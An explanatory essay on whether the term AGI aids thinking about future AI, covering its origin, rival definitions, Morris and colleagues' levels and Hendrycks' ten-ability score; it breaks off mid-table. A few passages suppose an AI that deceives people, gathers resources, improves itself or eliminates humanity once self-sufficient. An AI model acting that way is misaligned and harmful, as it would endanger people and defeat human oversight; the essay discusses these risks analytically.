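# Does Talk of AGI Help or Hinder Thinking About Future AI?

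## What AGI means and what the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of tasks, though people disagree about which tasks, which humans and by how much. The leading AI companies have named AGI as their goal, and much of the writing about the future of AI is organised around when it will arrive, what will happen to jobs afterwards and what governments should have ready by then. Some researchers think AGI's arrival is a sensible starting point. Others think the term has too many meanings to organise the discussion around, or that no single level of ability matters as much as the term implies.

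Reactions to OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, show the difficulty of defining AGI. In *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that he thought o3 was AGI, "seriously". His test was to ask it lots of questions and then consider how much smarter one had expected AGI to be. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this argument "half-assed" in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy* (2025). Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, wrote in a passage that Willison (2025) reposted that he did not know whether o3 was AGI, given the problems of definition, but that "Jagged AGI" seemed a fair name for something superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others.

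All three were talking about the same system, o3. In a follow-up reprinted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), Cowen conceded that o3 makes mistakes and that quite simple questions can trick it. He added that he did not mind if other people declined to call it AGI. In 2022, Marcus had defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", as quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). A model that gets easy questions wrong does not meet that definition, however well it does elsewhere, but it can still meet Cowen's. The two men probably disagree about o3's abilities as well, but even if they agreed about those, they could still disagree about whether it is AGI.

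Six months later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. The decade in the title was Karpathy's answer to a question about agents, AI systems that carry out work on their own. He wanted one he could hire like an employee or intern, and he said that current agents lacked, among other things, the ability to remember what they are told. He called the number an intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions in the field. Fortune (2025) reported it as a forecast that AGI was at least a decade away. Early in 2026, four scholars at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that current language models are already AGI. As Johnson relates in the university's account, their standard was the individual human, and no individual human knows everything or solves every problem.

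Cowen and Karpathy give very different dates for AGI, but they sound much alike on what it will do to the world. Cowen wrote that it is "not much of a social event per se" and that people will take a long time to use it properly. Karpathy sees AI as a continuation of centuries of automation and expects it to blend into ordinary economic growth.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in the 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, where he warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could each set off an arms race. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation.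 They did not have to be conscious or modeled on the brain. He also expected real systems to develop through "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence", which is close to what later writers mean when they call AI jagged.

Other people popularized the term. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative. When he asked friends for alternatives, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that somebody pointed out Gubrud's earlier use of the term only years later. The editors had rejected "strong AI", a phrase then in use, partly because it implied that everybody else's systems were weak. Philosophers also used that phrase for the claim that a machine which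 behaves as if it had a mind really has one. Goertzel had reservations about the new term too, because he thought that no real intelligence is totally general and that nobody has a clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

The term AGI drew a contrast with the AI of the time, which was "narrow". One program recognised postcodes, another filtered spam, and Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes AGI as an attempt to pull the field back towards its original aim of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research in those years, remembers the term as a pejorative that divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time, although some of the "narrow" work later helped the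 whole field advance. A rough meaning was enough for this contrast, because every existing system was so clearly narrow that nobody had to decide where generality began.

### The definitions and where they part

People now have to decide what counts as AGI, and they define it differently. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, has collected most of the definitions below. Legg and Marcus Hutter's comes from *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, which defines intelligence in any agent. Others have applied that definition to AGI.

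| Who | Wording | What has to be general | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Most paid work | Doing better than humans |
| Google DeepMind | "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" | Most mental tasks | Equalling humans |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | "can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can" | Every human mental capacity | The whole of human cognition |
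| François Chollet, AI researcher | "can efficiently acquire new skills outside of its training data" | Learning | Efficiency |
| Legg and Hutter | "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" | Success at goals | No human comparison |
| Pennachin and Goertzel | Solves varied problems and controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings" | Problem-solving and self-direction | An inner life |

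Google DeepMind sets a much lower bar for AGI, "most cognitive tasks", than its head does with "all the cognitive capabilities". OpenAI also sometimes uses a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

One large difference between definitions of AGI is whether they include physical work. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1970 a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. A later test, often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, required a machine to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions left out the physical world once it became obvious that robots would keep struggling with objects. Karpathy, who still prefers the older definition (any economically valuable task, at human level or better), calls this "a pretty major concession". He guesses that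 work a person could do from home makes up 10% to 20% of the economy. If he is roughly right, limiting the definition to "cognitive" work excludes most of the economy.

Definitions also differ on which humans AGI should be compared with. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarise them in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, "competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "expert" at the 90th and "virtuoso" at the 99th. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a well-educated adult, and the San Diego scholars use any individual person. The plural in "outperform humans" is also ambiguous, because it could mean beating the typical worker in each occupation or the best one, and no single human does either. *The Relativity of AGI*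 (2026) argues that "human-level" cannot define anything precisely, because there is no standard set of tasks and no agreed way to add abilities together, and because people are good mainly at what their surroundings and culture have prepared them for.

Chollet objects that most of the table confuses skill with intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account what its makers built in, how much experience it has had, and how much the new tasks differ from the old. With unlimited practice, a system can become highly skilled at any number of tasks and still have almost no ability to handle a new one. Two systems with identical scores may therefore differ greatly in intelligence if one needed a thousand times as much practice. Legg and Hutter also want an agent that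 can adapt, but they judge it by its performance. If a system does well in a wide range of environments, they write in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), "that is all that matters".

The last choice is whether to define AGI by its abilities or by its effects. OpenAI's charter ties AGI to economically valuable work, whereas the San Diego scholars regard profitability as a possible result of general intelligence, not part of what it is.

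These choices sort the definitions into three families: impact, internals and behaviour. An impact definition identifies AGI by its effects on work or society. OpenAI's charter leans this way, and so does the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson's "employment test". Jasmine Sun's *agi (disambiguation)* describes the test as measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. An internals definition depends on how the system works or what goes on inside it. Pennachin and Goertzel's, which refers to the system's thoughts and worries, is an example. A behaviour definition depends only on what the system can do when tested. Legg and Hutter's definition belongs here, as does that of Morris and colleagues, who reviewed nine earlier definitions and case studies. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they put performance ahead of the processes behind it.

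Some definitions fit more than one family. Chollet measures behaviour, but a test score alone cannot settle his question, since one also has to know how the system acquired its skill. Gubrud's original definition belongs to all three families because it includes brain-like complexity, reasoning and use in place of people. Critics find flaws in each family, but the more immediate problem is that the three kinds of definition need not be met at the same time. A system could pass every test of behaviour years before it changed the economy, while the question of how it works inside remained open.

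Four related terms recur in the debate. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the term used in surveys of AI researchers, means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has used the same initials for a lower standard, machines that can do most professions as well as a typical human. Transformative AI is AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, even if it lacks many human abilities. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in most or all domains. Jaggedness means that AI is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others.

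### Four tests and four positions

The question of whether talk of AGI "helps" is too vague to answer as it stands, but it can be split into four narrower questions that are easier to answer. These apply to any frame, meaning any idea around which people organise a discussion.

People can mean different things by AGI. Toner imagines three people discussing it. One means o3 with access to tools, another means an AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a brain, consciousness included. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, complained in a 2022 post, preserved on New Savanna, that such discussions tend to be pointless for this reason. He thought the word worked more like a shibboleth, showing which group the speaker belongs to.

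Part of the dispute is whether talk of AGI yields predictions that can fail. "AGI by 2030" can turn out wrong only if the forecaster has said beforehand what would count as AGI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an interviewer in 2024 that the two of them would probably not agree even on the year in which AGI had arrived. If he is right, a forecast that gives only a date is very hard to prove wrong.

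Gubrud's version of AGI served his purpose well because it directed attention to what mattered, a war machine that could run without people. Sun thinks today's version directs attention badly, and compares it with talk of climate tipping points, where people ask whether they have reached the threshold yet while the damage builds up unevenly.

The dispute is partly about whether the term AGI helps people decide what to do. A legislator, for example, has to know which systems a rule covers. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that a regulation to fit every definition of AGI is "simply impossible".

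A frame can pass some of these tests and fail others. In the early 2000s, the term AGI drew attention to breadth, which the field was neglecting, even though the term had no agreed definition. A very exact definition could pass the tests of shared meaning and prediction but still direct everyone's attention to something unimportant. Much of the disagreement arises because people differ on which test they care about most.

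Defenders of AGI as a starting point think the prospect of machines that can do broadly what people do is important and clear enough to organise thinking about the future. Others, including Morris, Hendrycks and their colleagues, would keep the term but fix its vagueness by measuring AGI by degrees instead of setting a single threshold. Critics who call the frame misleading argue that the word covers too many different things, or that no single level of capability has the significance people attach to AGI. Others, including Toner, would replace the term. They think anyone who expects a great change should name the specific development that would cause it, such as AI that does all of AI research by itself, and explain why it would.

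## The case for AGI as a useful starting point

Even Morris (2025), in *Please Stop Talking About AGI*, grants that mentioning AGI is "usually a good jumping-off point" for discussing what future AI will be able to do. Defenders of the term mostly accept that its meaning is unclear. They think it is useful anyway, for reasons that range from a theory of intelligence to the needs of people who write contingency plans.

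### Two uses of the word

Toner wants to retire the term "AGI", but her account of how people use it also gives the simplest argument in its favour. People sometimes use it to say that AI still has far to go and that much more capable systems are possible. At other times they use it to predict a phase change, after which things will work quite differently.

A vague word is good enough for pointing at something far away. A commenter on Gordon Worley's *AGI is Here* (2026) compares AGI to a house. From the other side of the city, "Which way is my house?" has a simple answer, even though a house is not a single point. Someone standing in the yard can't get a useful answer to the same question. In the early 2000s, when every AI system was narrow, AGI was still far enough away for the vague term to give researchers a direction.

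The obvious objection is that AI is no longer far away. The commenter who used the house analogy agrees, and has felt "inside the house" since GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Toner thinks "AGI" had stopped being a useful term by late 2022, when ChatGPT turned out to be meaningfully general but below human level in most respects. She suggests now using "superintelligence" for AI that is still far off.

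But how far away AGI seems also depends on who is listening. Steven Byrnes, who works on AGI safety, wrote the short FAQ *Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) for a broad audience. He thinks that a random person who has used ChatGPT, if asked to imagine something "like ChatGPT but better", will describe today's world with fewer made-up answers and better essays. He has in mind an AI that can take some seed capital and found a company as skilfully as the best human chief executive working remotely, with millions of copies running at ten cents an hour each. To most listeners, that still seems far away. The abbreviation may not help them imagine it, though. According to Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, only about 10% of the public seem to know what the letters stand for, and only 70% of people at the biggest AI conference. For a general audience, the example of an AI founding a company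 is probably more useful than the term "AGI".

Todd also gives the clearest argument for the phase change. He concedes that breadth and skill are continuous scales, so any line across them is arbitrary, but he thinks the human level is a natural place to draw one. An AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool that makes workers more productive, while one that can do almost everything people do is more like an addition to the workforce, or even a new species. Economic growth stayed at about 2% a year through the introduction of electricity, computers and the internet. AI workers that a company can copy might raise that rate, and if they could also do AI research, he thinks a century of scientific progress might take ten years.

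One commenter on Byrnes's FAQ doubted that any line separates AI tools from a new intelligent species. The commenter argued that language models will gradually come to look like such a species if they are given longer memories, more senses, a robot body and better reasoning, and that when people stop calling them tools is subjective. Byrnes answered that someone who already pictures this future isn't his target audience. His answer supports using the term "AGI" for teaching, but it doesn't show that anything changes abruptly.

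The argument about labour gives a better answer, because it shows how gradual progress can have an abrupt effect. A firm that automates its tasks one at a time needs human staff until it has automated the last essential one, and it can expand by buying more computers only after that. It is uncertain whether economies work like this, and Karpathy, for example, expects no abrupt change.

Using "AGI" as a warning also requires some restraint. Worley announced that AGI had arrived, partly to wake people up. He meant a "minimum viable" version, which can think, plan, pursue goals and attempt most tasks. One commenter replied that the announcement might underwhelm people and make them less inclined to listen next time. The commenter thought that showing what AI could do three years ago, last year and last month would alarm them more reliably. Todd also worries that people will ask why so little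 has changed if AGI is already here.

### General intelligence as a real kind

A more ambitious argument is that general intelligence is a real kind of thing, as gold is. Once a jeweller knows that a ring is gold, she knows that it won't rust and roughly at what temperature it will melt, without testing either. If general intelligence is a kind like this, then once we knew that a system had it, we could infer, without checking every task, that the system could automate AI research and much of the economy. That would make AGI an excellent starting point for thinking about future AI.

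Thane Ruthenis defends a strong version in *A case for the least forgiving take on alignment* (2023), holding that a system either is generally intelligent or isn't. He offers two precedents. The first is Turing-completeness, which shows that some abilities are all-or-nothing. A set of rules for handling data is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory, and a set that falls just short is not. The second is probability theory, which shows that some abilities allow only one correct method, because a few simple requirements for consistent reasoning leave only one possible set of rules.

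Ruthenis thinks human thought is like this. People can model anything they can describe mathematically, and they can group details into new objects that follow their own rules, as when they treat a series of chess moves as a strategy or a crowd of traders as a market. In the discussion that followed, he split the requirement in two. A mind must be able to model any new environment, and have a way of planning that works with any model it builds. For example, a person can hear the rules of an unfamiliar game and work out a strategy before playing, whereas an animal learns about a new fruit by eating it.

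One of his readers objected that computers have been Turing-complete for decades, and that people have combined them with planning algorithms in many ways without a matching jump in results. Another asked whether any humans have the property. If they do, a machine that acquires it might be no more able to take over the world than most people. This is a good objection to the idea that danger follows directly from generality, but it weakens the economic claim less, since cheap copies of an ordinary competent worker would be enough to change the economy.

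One reader suggested a compromise based on the geometric series a + ar + ar² and so on. Its sum is 2a when r is 0.5, 5a when r is 0.8 and 10a when r is 0.9, but it has no finite value when r is 1. Ability could similarly improve in small steps, with growing returns, and still reach a point where its character changes. Another reader proposed testing the theory by measuring how well language models solve unfamiliar problems, and predicted steady improvement instead of a leap from nothing to human level. People in the discussion thought a good enough test would be hard to build.

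A system that is an AGI in this strong sense can transform the economy, but a system that is not may still do so by other means. Todd mentions that an AI could be superb at scientific research and useless at most other jobs. Danger doesn't require generality either, since a virus can kill millions of people without any intelligence. Learning that a system is not an AGI therefore removes only one of the reasons to expect great changes from it. For example, the preprint *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* argues that people who see general intelligence in the fluency and test scores of language models are confused about what performance shows. Even if that is entirely right, language models could still put many people out of work.

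People who think that general intelligence is real and that language models lack it have to explain why the models can do so much. Some of them use an analogy with the Taylor series, a way of building up a complicated curve from simple terms. Near zero, the formula x − x³/6 is almost the same as the sine of x. At x = 0.5 it gives 0.4792, and the true value is 0.4794. At x = 5 it gives about −15.8, and the true value is about −0.96. Adding terms widens the region in which the formula is accurate, and the infinite series equals the sine everywhere. But nobody can build anything with infinitely many terms, so in practice the difference between the real function and an approximation matters a great deal.

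In this analogy, general intelligence is the curve, and a language model is an approximation that works well near its training data and worse further away. We would expect such a model to have uneven abilities, to need far more computing power than a general intelligence, and to have trouble opening up new fields without help. Reasoning about the model as if it were a person would also be risky.

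The two views lead to different predictions about a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If models are acquiring the general skill of managing long projects, the growth of their horizons should start to accelerate. If they are only approximating that skill, the existing trend may continue for as long as developers keep adding data and computing power. But an acceleration wouldn't show which view is right, because it could also come from AI tools speeding up AI research.

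The argument's weak point is how to tell whether a system belongs to the kind. If that takes thousands of tests on unfamiliar tasks, the shortcut saves no work. One reply is to test only the ability to learn. A commenter on *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* (2025) credits Byrnes with the idea that AGI is about not knowing how to do something and then figuring it out. This is close to Chollet's definition, and it replaces an endless list of skills with one. Still, figuring out a new board game is weak evidence that a system could figure out a new branch of biology, unless we already believe that both use the same ability. Whether they do is partly an empirical question about whether AI abilities rise together.

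Knowing that a system was generally intelligent might also be less informative than the argument implies. In *Ways to think about AGI*, Evans points out that we don't know what kind of AGI we would get. It might scale up to a hundred times a person's intelligence, or it might be much faster than a person but no cleverer.

Weaker versions of the argument don't need an all-or-nothing property. In *Real AGI* (2024), Seth Herd describes AGI as a whole mind that can reason, reflect on its own thinking, act on its own and keep learning from experience. He expects these abilities to strengthen each other. For example, a system that remembers the results of slow reasoning can reason more efficiently next time. The combination could therefore matter much more than any one part, even if engineers add the parts one by one. A commenter replied that connecting them would be much harder than Herd supposed,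 because the connections would have to be learned too. Herd had found this very difficult in two earlier projects, but he thought language models had made it easier because they are general enough to control the other components.

Some critics say the term AGI refers to nothing. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." The philosopher Shannon Vallor compares general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* accepts much of this and still defends the term. "Word processor" isn't a scientific category either, and machines still can't do everything that involves words. But everybody knows what a word processor is, and it transformed office work. AGI would likewise be a package covering enough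 intellectual tasks for employers to stop hiring people to do them.

Defining AGI as a machine that employers use instead of people avoids Vallor's objection, but it also makes the claim that AGI would transform work true by definition. The claim then can't help anyone predict the transformation from some other fact about the machine. Ruthenis's version would be far more informative if it were true, but it is also much easier to doubt.

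### Civilisation without human labour

Some people use "AGI" to mean the point at which civilisation could keep developing without any human labour. Until then, AI depends on people to run power stations, mine metals and repair chip factories. After that, machines could do all this work and keep inventing new technology by themselves. Superintelligence would be a further point, at which people could no longer correct anything the machines would not correct.

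Whether AI has reached this stage depends on whether its abilities are sufficient when taken together, which a test score can't show. Suppose that machines pass 990 tests out of a thousand. If the ten they fail include maintaining the equipment that makes chips, they still need people, but if the ten are things like telling good jokes, they may not. This matters in practice because, as long as machines need human workers, people can refuse to supply the machines, and an AI that got rid of humanity would soon run out of electricity or parts.

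The main objection is that catastrophe could come long before AI is self-sufficient. Killing everyone is easier than killing everyone and then keeping an industrial economy running, and a badly designed system might do the first without being able to do the second. Defenders can accept that danger begins earlier, because they claim only that self-sufficiency is the point at which an AI with long-term aims could pursue those aims without people.

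It is also unclear whether "AGI" is the right name for this. Most current definitions leave out physical work, so a system could meet them and still depend on people to lay cables. Byrnes avoids the problem because the AGI he describes can pilot remote-controlled robots with great skill after very little practice. Todd lists AI that can make its own chips and solar panels separately from AI that does remote office work. Toner's term, "self-sufficient AI", is plainer. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, rejects the claim that we already have AGI and thinks people should describe clearer milestones whether or not we have it. The argument is a good reason to think about whole civilisations and not just tasks, but it supports only the most demanding idea of AGI.

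### The need for a shorthand

People who discuss future AI every day can't restate a full definition in each article or comment, so they need a short name, such as "AGI", for the sort of AI that would transform the world. When they have an exact question, such as whether a given model could do its developer's research unaided, they can drop the general term and ask that question directly. The term also distinguishes developers like OpenAI and Anthropic, which are trying to build something broadly capable, from a company that makes image generators.

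Togelius (2025), in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, argues that AGI is undefinable and unlikely ever to be a useful concept. He had recently published a short book titled *Artificial General Intelligence*, so he evidently found the phrase useful for telling readers what the book was about. Other critics worry that people who focus on when AGI will arrive may neglect what particular systems will be able to do and what those abilities would make possible. An AI could become very dangerous in a few fields while remaining far below human level in others, and people waiting for AGI might not notice.

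Defenders reply that a general word doesn't prevent detailed analysis. Doctors talk about "cancer" and still distinguish dozens of diseases when they choose a treatment. If too few people are working out which abilities make AI dangerous, more people should do that work, and banning a word won't make that happen. This is partly right, but it assumes that people specify what they mean when they need to. Milan, in *agi considered harmful*, observes that everyone now says AGI isn't well specified and then talks about AGI timelines anyway. Milan compares this to people who say that an Ivy League education doesn't really indicate quality but still give a lot of weight to Ivy League degrees.

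Replacing the term "AGI" has drawbacks too. Todd likes "transformative AI", which names the effect that people care about, but he notes that it hasn't caught on and that almost all internet searches are for "AI" and "AGI". He still concludes that people should say something more precise whenever they can. Establishing a new definition of "AGI" is no easier. When Herd proposed one, a reader found it coherent but asked him not to attach it to "AGI", because the term already had too many competing definitions.

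Many people keep the word AGI and add an adjective. Herd writes of "real" AGI, Worley of "minimum viable" AGI and Mollick of "jagged" AGI. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, uses both "jagged" and "operational". He used to complain that AGI distracted from making models useful, and he now says he was wrong. The adjectives suggest that the term alone is no longer clear enough for a careful writer, but also that these writers would rather qualify it than introduce a term nobody knows.

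### AGI as a planning scenario

Planners can use the idea of AGI without agreeing on when it will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the American policy research organisation RAND, compares AGI forecasts to the scenarios that defence planners use. Governments prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack like 9/11 even if they consider these events unlikely and experts haven't settled the probability. They choose scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and need preparation that nobody has done yet. Sarma and colleagues want agencies to plan for AI in the same way, including cases in which progress is very fast, and they note that plans for hard cases often help in easier ones.

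When preparing for future AI, thinking about what AGI would be like is more useful than estimating when it might arrive. Someone in 1700 who wanted to prepare for the industrial revolution would have gained little from a good guess at the decade, and much more from knowing which trades would change first.

Byrnes questions the idea of waiting until AGI is obviously close, asking what the warning would look like, how many years would be left after it, and who exactly would act. People similarly used to say that "we" would stop emitting carbon dioxide once climate change became obvious enough. Planners also don't have to agree that AGI has arrived before they act. A commenter on Worley's post recalls the philosopher Toby Ord's comparison to hikers climbing a mountain into cloud, who may never agree on when they entered it but should rope themselves together at some point.

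A critic could answer that officials can do this planning just as well without using the term AGI. Sarma and colleagues propose specific warning signs: AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. They also tie different policies to different evidence. Safety measures should follow changes in particular abilities and their effect on existing risks, such as cyberattacks, while help for workers can follow observed job losses.

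But somebody has to choose the warning signs. An AI completing a several-week software project would interest a security planner because it suggests that AI might soon do the work of the people who build AI, and that thought comes from the AGI scenario. The idea of AGI can be a good starting point even if the finished plan doesn't mention it.

Planners still have to agree on what the scenario contains. Sarma and colleagues define AGI mainly by economically valuable work, much as OpenAI's charter does. A labour ministry could plan for that, but a defence ministry that had self-sufficient machines in mind would need a different plan. Defence planners also know far more about what a war over Taiwan would involve than anyone knows about AGI. Planners could deal with this by writing several AGI scenarios, each specifying what the machines can do and what they still need people for.

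## The case for keeping AGI and measuring it by degrees

A planner who writes several AGI scenarios no longer treats AGI as something that either has or hasn't arrived, and some researchers would take the same approach to the whole discussion. They think the term is worth keeping and the trouble comes from asking a yes-or-no question about it. "Tall" has no exact boundary either, but this rarely matters because people can give a height in centimetres. General ability is harder to measure because it covers many skills, so somebody has to choose the skills, score each one and decide whether to add up the scores.

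### Levels of AGI

The best-known scale comes from Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They rate a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard). They based the scale on the standard levels for self-driving cars, which they think made discussion of those cars clearer. The examples in the table are theirs, from 2023.

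| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a spelling and grammar checker | None yet |
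| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None yet |

The percentiles cover only people who have the relevant skill. For example, Morris and colleagues would compare a model's English writing with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A system's overall level is the one it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023 the best language models wrote short essays and simple code at the competent level but were at the emerging level on most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so they counted as "Emerging AGI". Morris and colleagues renamed level 4 "Exceptional" in their 2025 update of the paper, and Todd notes that they still put AI at the emerging level.

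Morris and colleagues also set rules for what should count as AGI. A system needs only the potential to do the work, because laws or ethical concerns might keep a capable system out of use. It must be able to learn new tasks and ask for help when it needs it. Being able to do physical work would make it more general, but they don't require it.

One advantage of the levels is that they put rival definitions on the same scale. Morris and colleagues match the emerging level with the definition used by two researchers who claimed in 2023 that language models were already AGI. They match the competent level with Legg's early definition and the virtuoso level with the one in OpenAI's charter. People who seem to disagree about whether AGI has arrived may just have different levels in mind. Clark, who in 2022 had found most talk of AGI pointless, was hopeful about the levels. In *Import AI 348* (Clark,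 2023), he suggested that the next time people tried to define AGI in policy, others could point them to the levels and move on to what to do about it.

The scale has degrees of performance but only two kinds of breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise this and propose five levels of generality, based on how many kinds of task an agent has mastered. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) instead adds a category between narrow and general for systems such as Med-Gemini, a medical model that combines expert skill in one field with broader but weaker abilities.

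Even with finer columns, somebody has to list the tasks. Suppose the list has 100 tasks and a system reaches the skilled median on 49. If it reaches the median on two more, it moves from emerging to competent AGI, though it has hardly changed. A different list might have put it there a year earlier. Morris and colleagues accept that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standard set of tasks, and they didn't supply one.

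### Autonomy and risk

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from ability because people can choose how much freedom to give a system. Their autonomy scale runs from AI as a tool, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as an agent that acts alone. A bank could have a model suggest payments to a clerk or let the same model make the payments on its own, and the second use is riskier even though the model is no more capable. According to Clark, the risks at the top of the autonomy scale include the concentration of power and misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its makers didn't intend.

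Morris and colleagues tie risks to levels partly because other people use "AGI" to mark the point at which extreme risks begin, when a system might deceive people, gather resources or improve itself. A single threshold gives a regulator little guidance about weaker systems. They want each level to have its own tests, list of risks and recommended ways for people to work with the system.

Morris and colleagues add that the order in which a system acquires its skills may matter for safety. For example, a model that mastered chemical engineering before it was any good at ethical reasoning could be dangerous. Its overall level wouldn't reveal this, because a model can be expert in chemistry and still be at the emerging level on most tasks. They therefore recommend that developers publish each model's mixture of levels across tasks.

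### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* replaces "most tasks" with a fixed list of abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues take the list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built over decades by giving people many tests and finding which scores tend to rise and fall together. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. One version has sixteen broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones and derived their ten from the rest.

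Each of the ten is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI.

| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
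| Working memory | Pick out the nonsense words in a short list and put them in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
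| Speed | React to a signal; compare numbers quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Measured by total score alone, AI went from about a quarter of the way to AGI to more than half in two years, but the gains were uneven. Ten of the 30 extra points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing, and none came from long-term memory or speed. Just three abilities (knowledge, literacy and mathematics) supply 29 of GPT-5's 57 points.

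Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable. If memory storage counted double, GPT-5 would score about 52%. The ceiling on each ability matters more than the weights. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a successor that could prove important new theorems wouldn't gain any points for it. The ceiling is deliberate, since the score measures how close a system is to a well-educated adult, but it means the score doesn't reflect abilities far above the human level.

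The zero for storage also depends on what counts as memory. A model can seem to remember things if developers give it a very long text to work from or let it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and don't accept them as a replacement for memory. They think long inputs take a lot of computing power and won't be enough for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

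In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. Todd guessed in early 2026 that GPT-5.4 would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, if it had suitable software around it, but he doubted it would reach 100%. He also suspected that even 100% wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to test. In November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the figures Hendrycks and colleagues had published. The score can't do much to track progress if nobody tests newer models.

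### What an average hides

Suppose system A scores 60 out of 100 on all ten abilities, while system B scores 100 on six and 0 on the other four. Both average 60, so the average hides the most important difference between them, which is that B can't do four of the ten things at all.

The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, does show this difference. It is 60 for A and 0 for B, because a single zero makes the product zero. But B's six perfect scores then have no effect on the result. B gets the same result as a system that scored 0 on everything, and it would stay at 0 even if its developers raised three of its four zeros to 100.

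In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area, and that a plain average wrongly lets strengths make up for gaps. He instead raises each score to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. When p is 1, this gives the ordinary average, and low scores count for more as p falls. At 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean. Fourati's final measure is the average of the results for all values of p from −1 to 1.

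| Summary | System A | System B |
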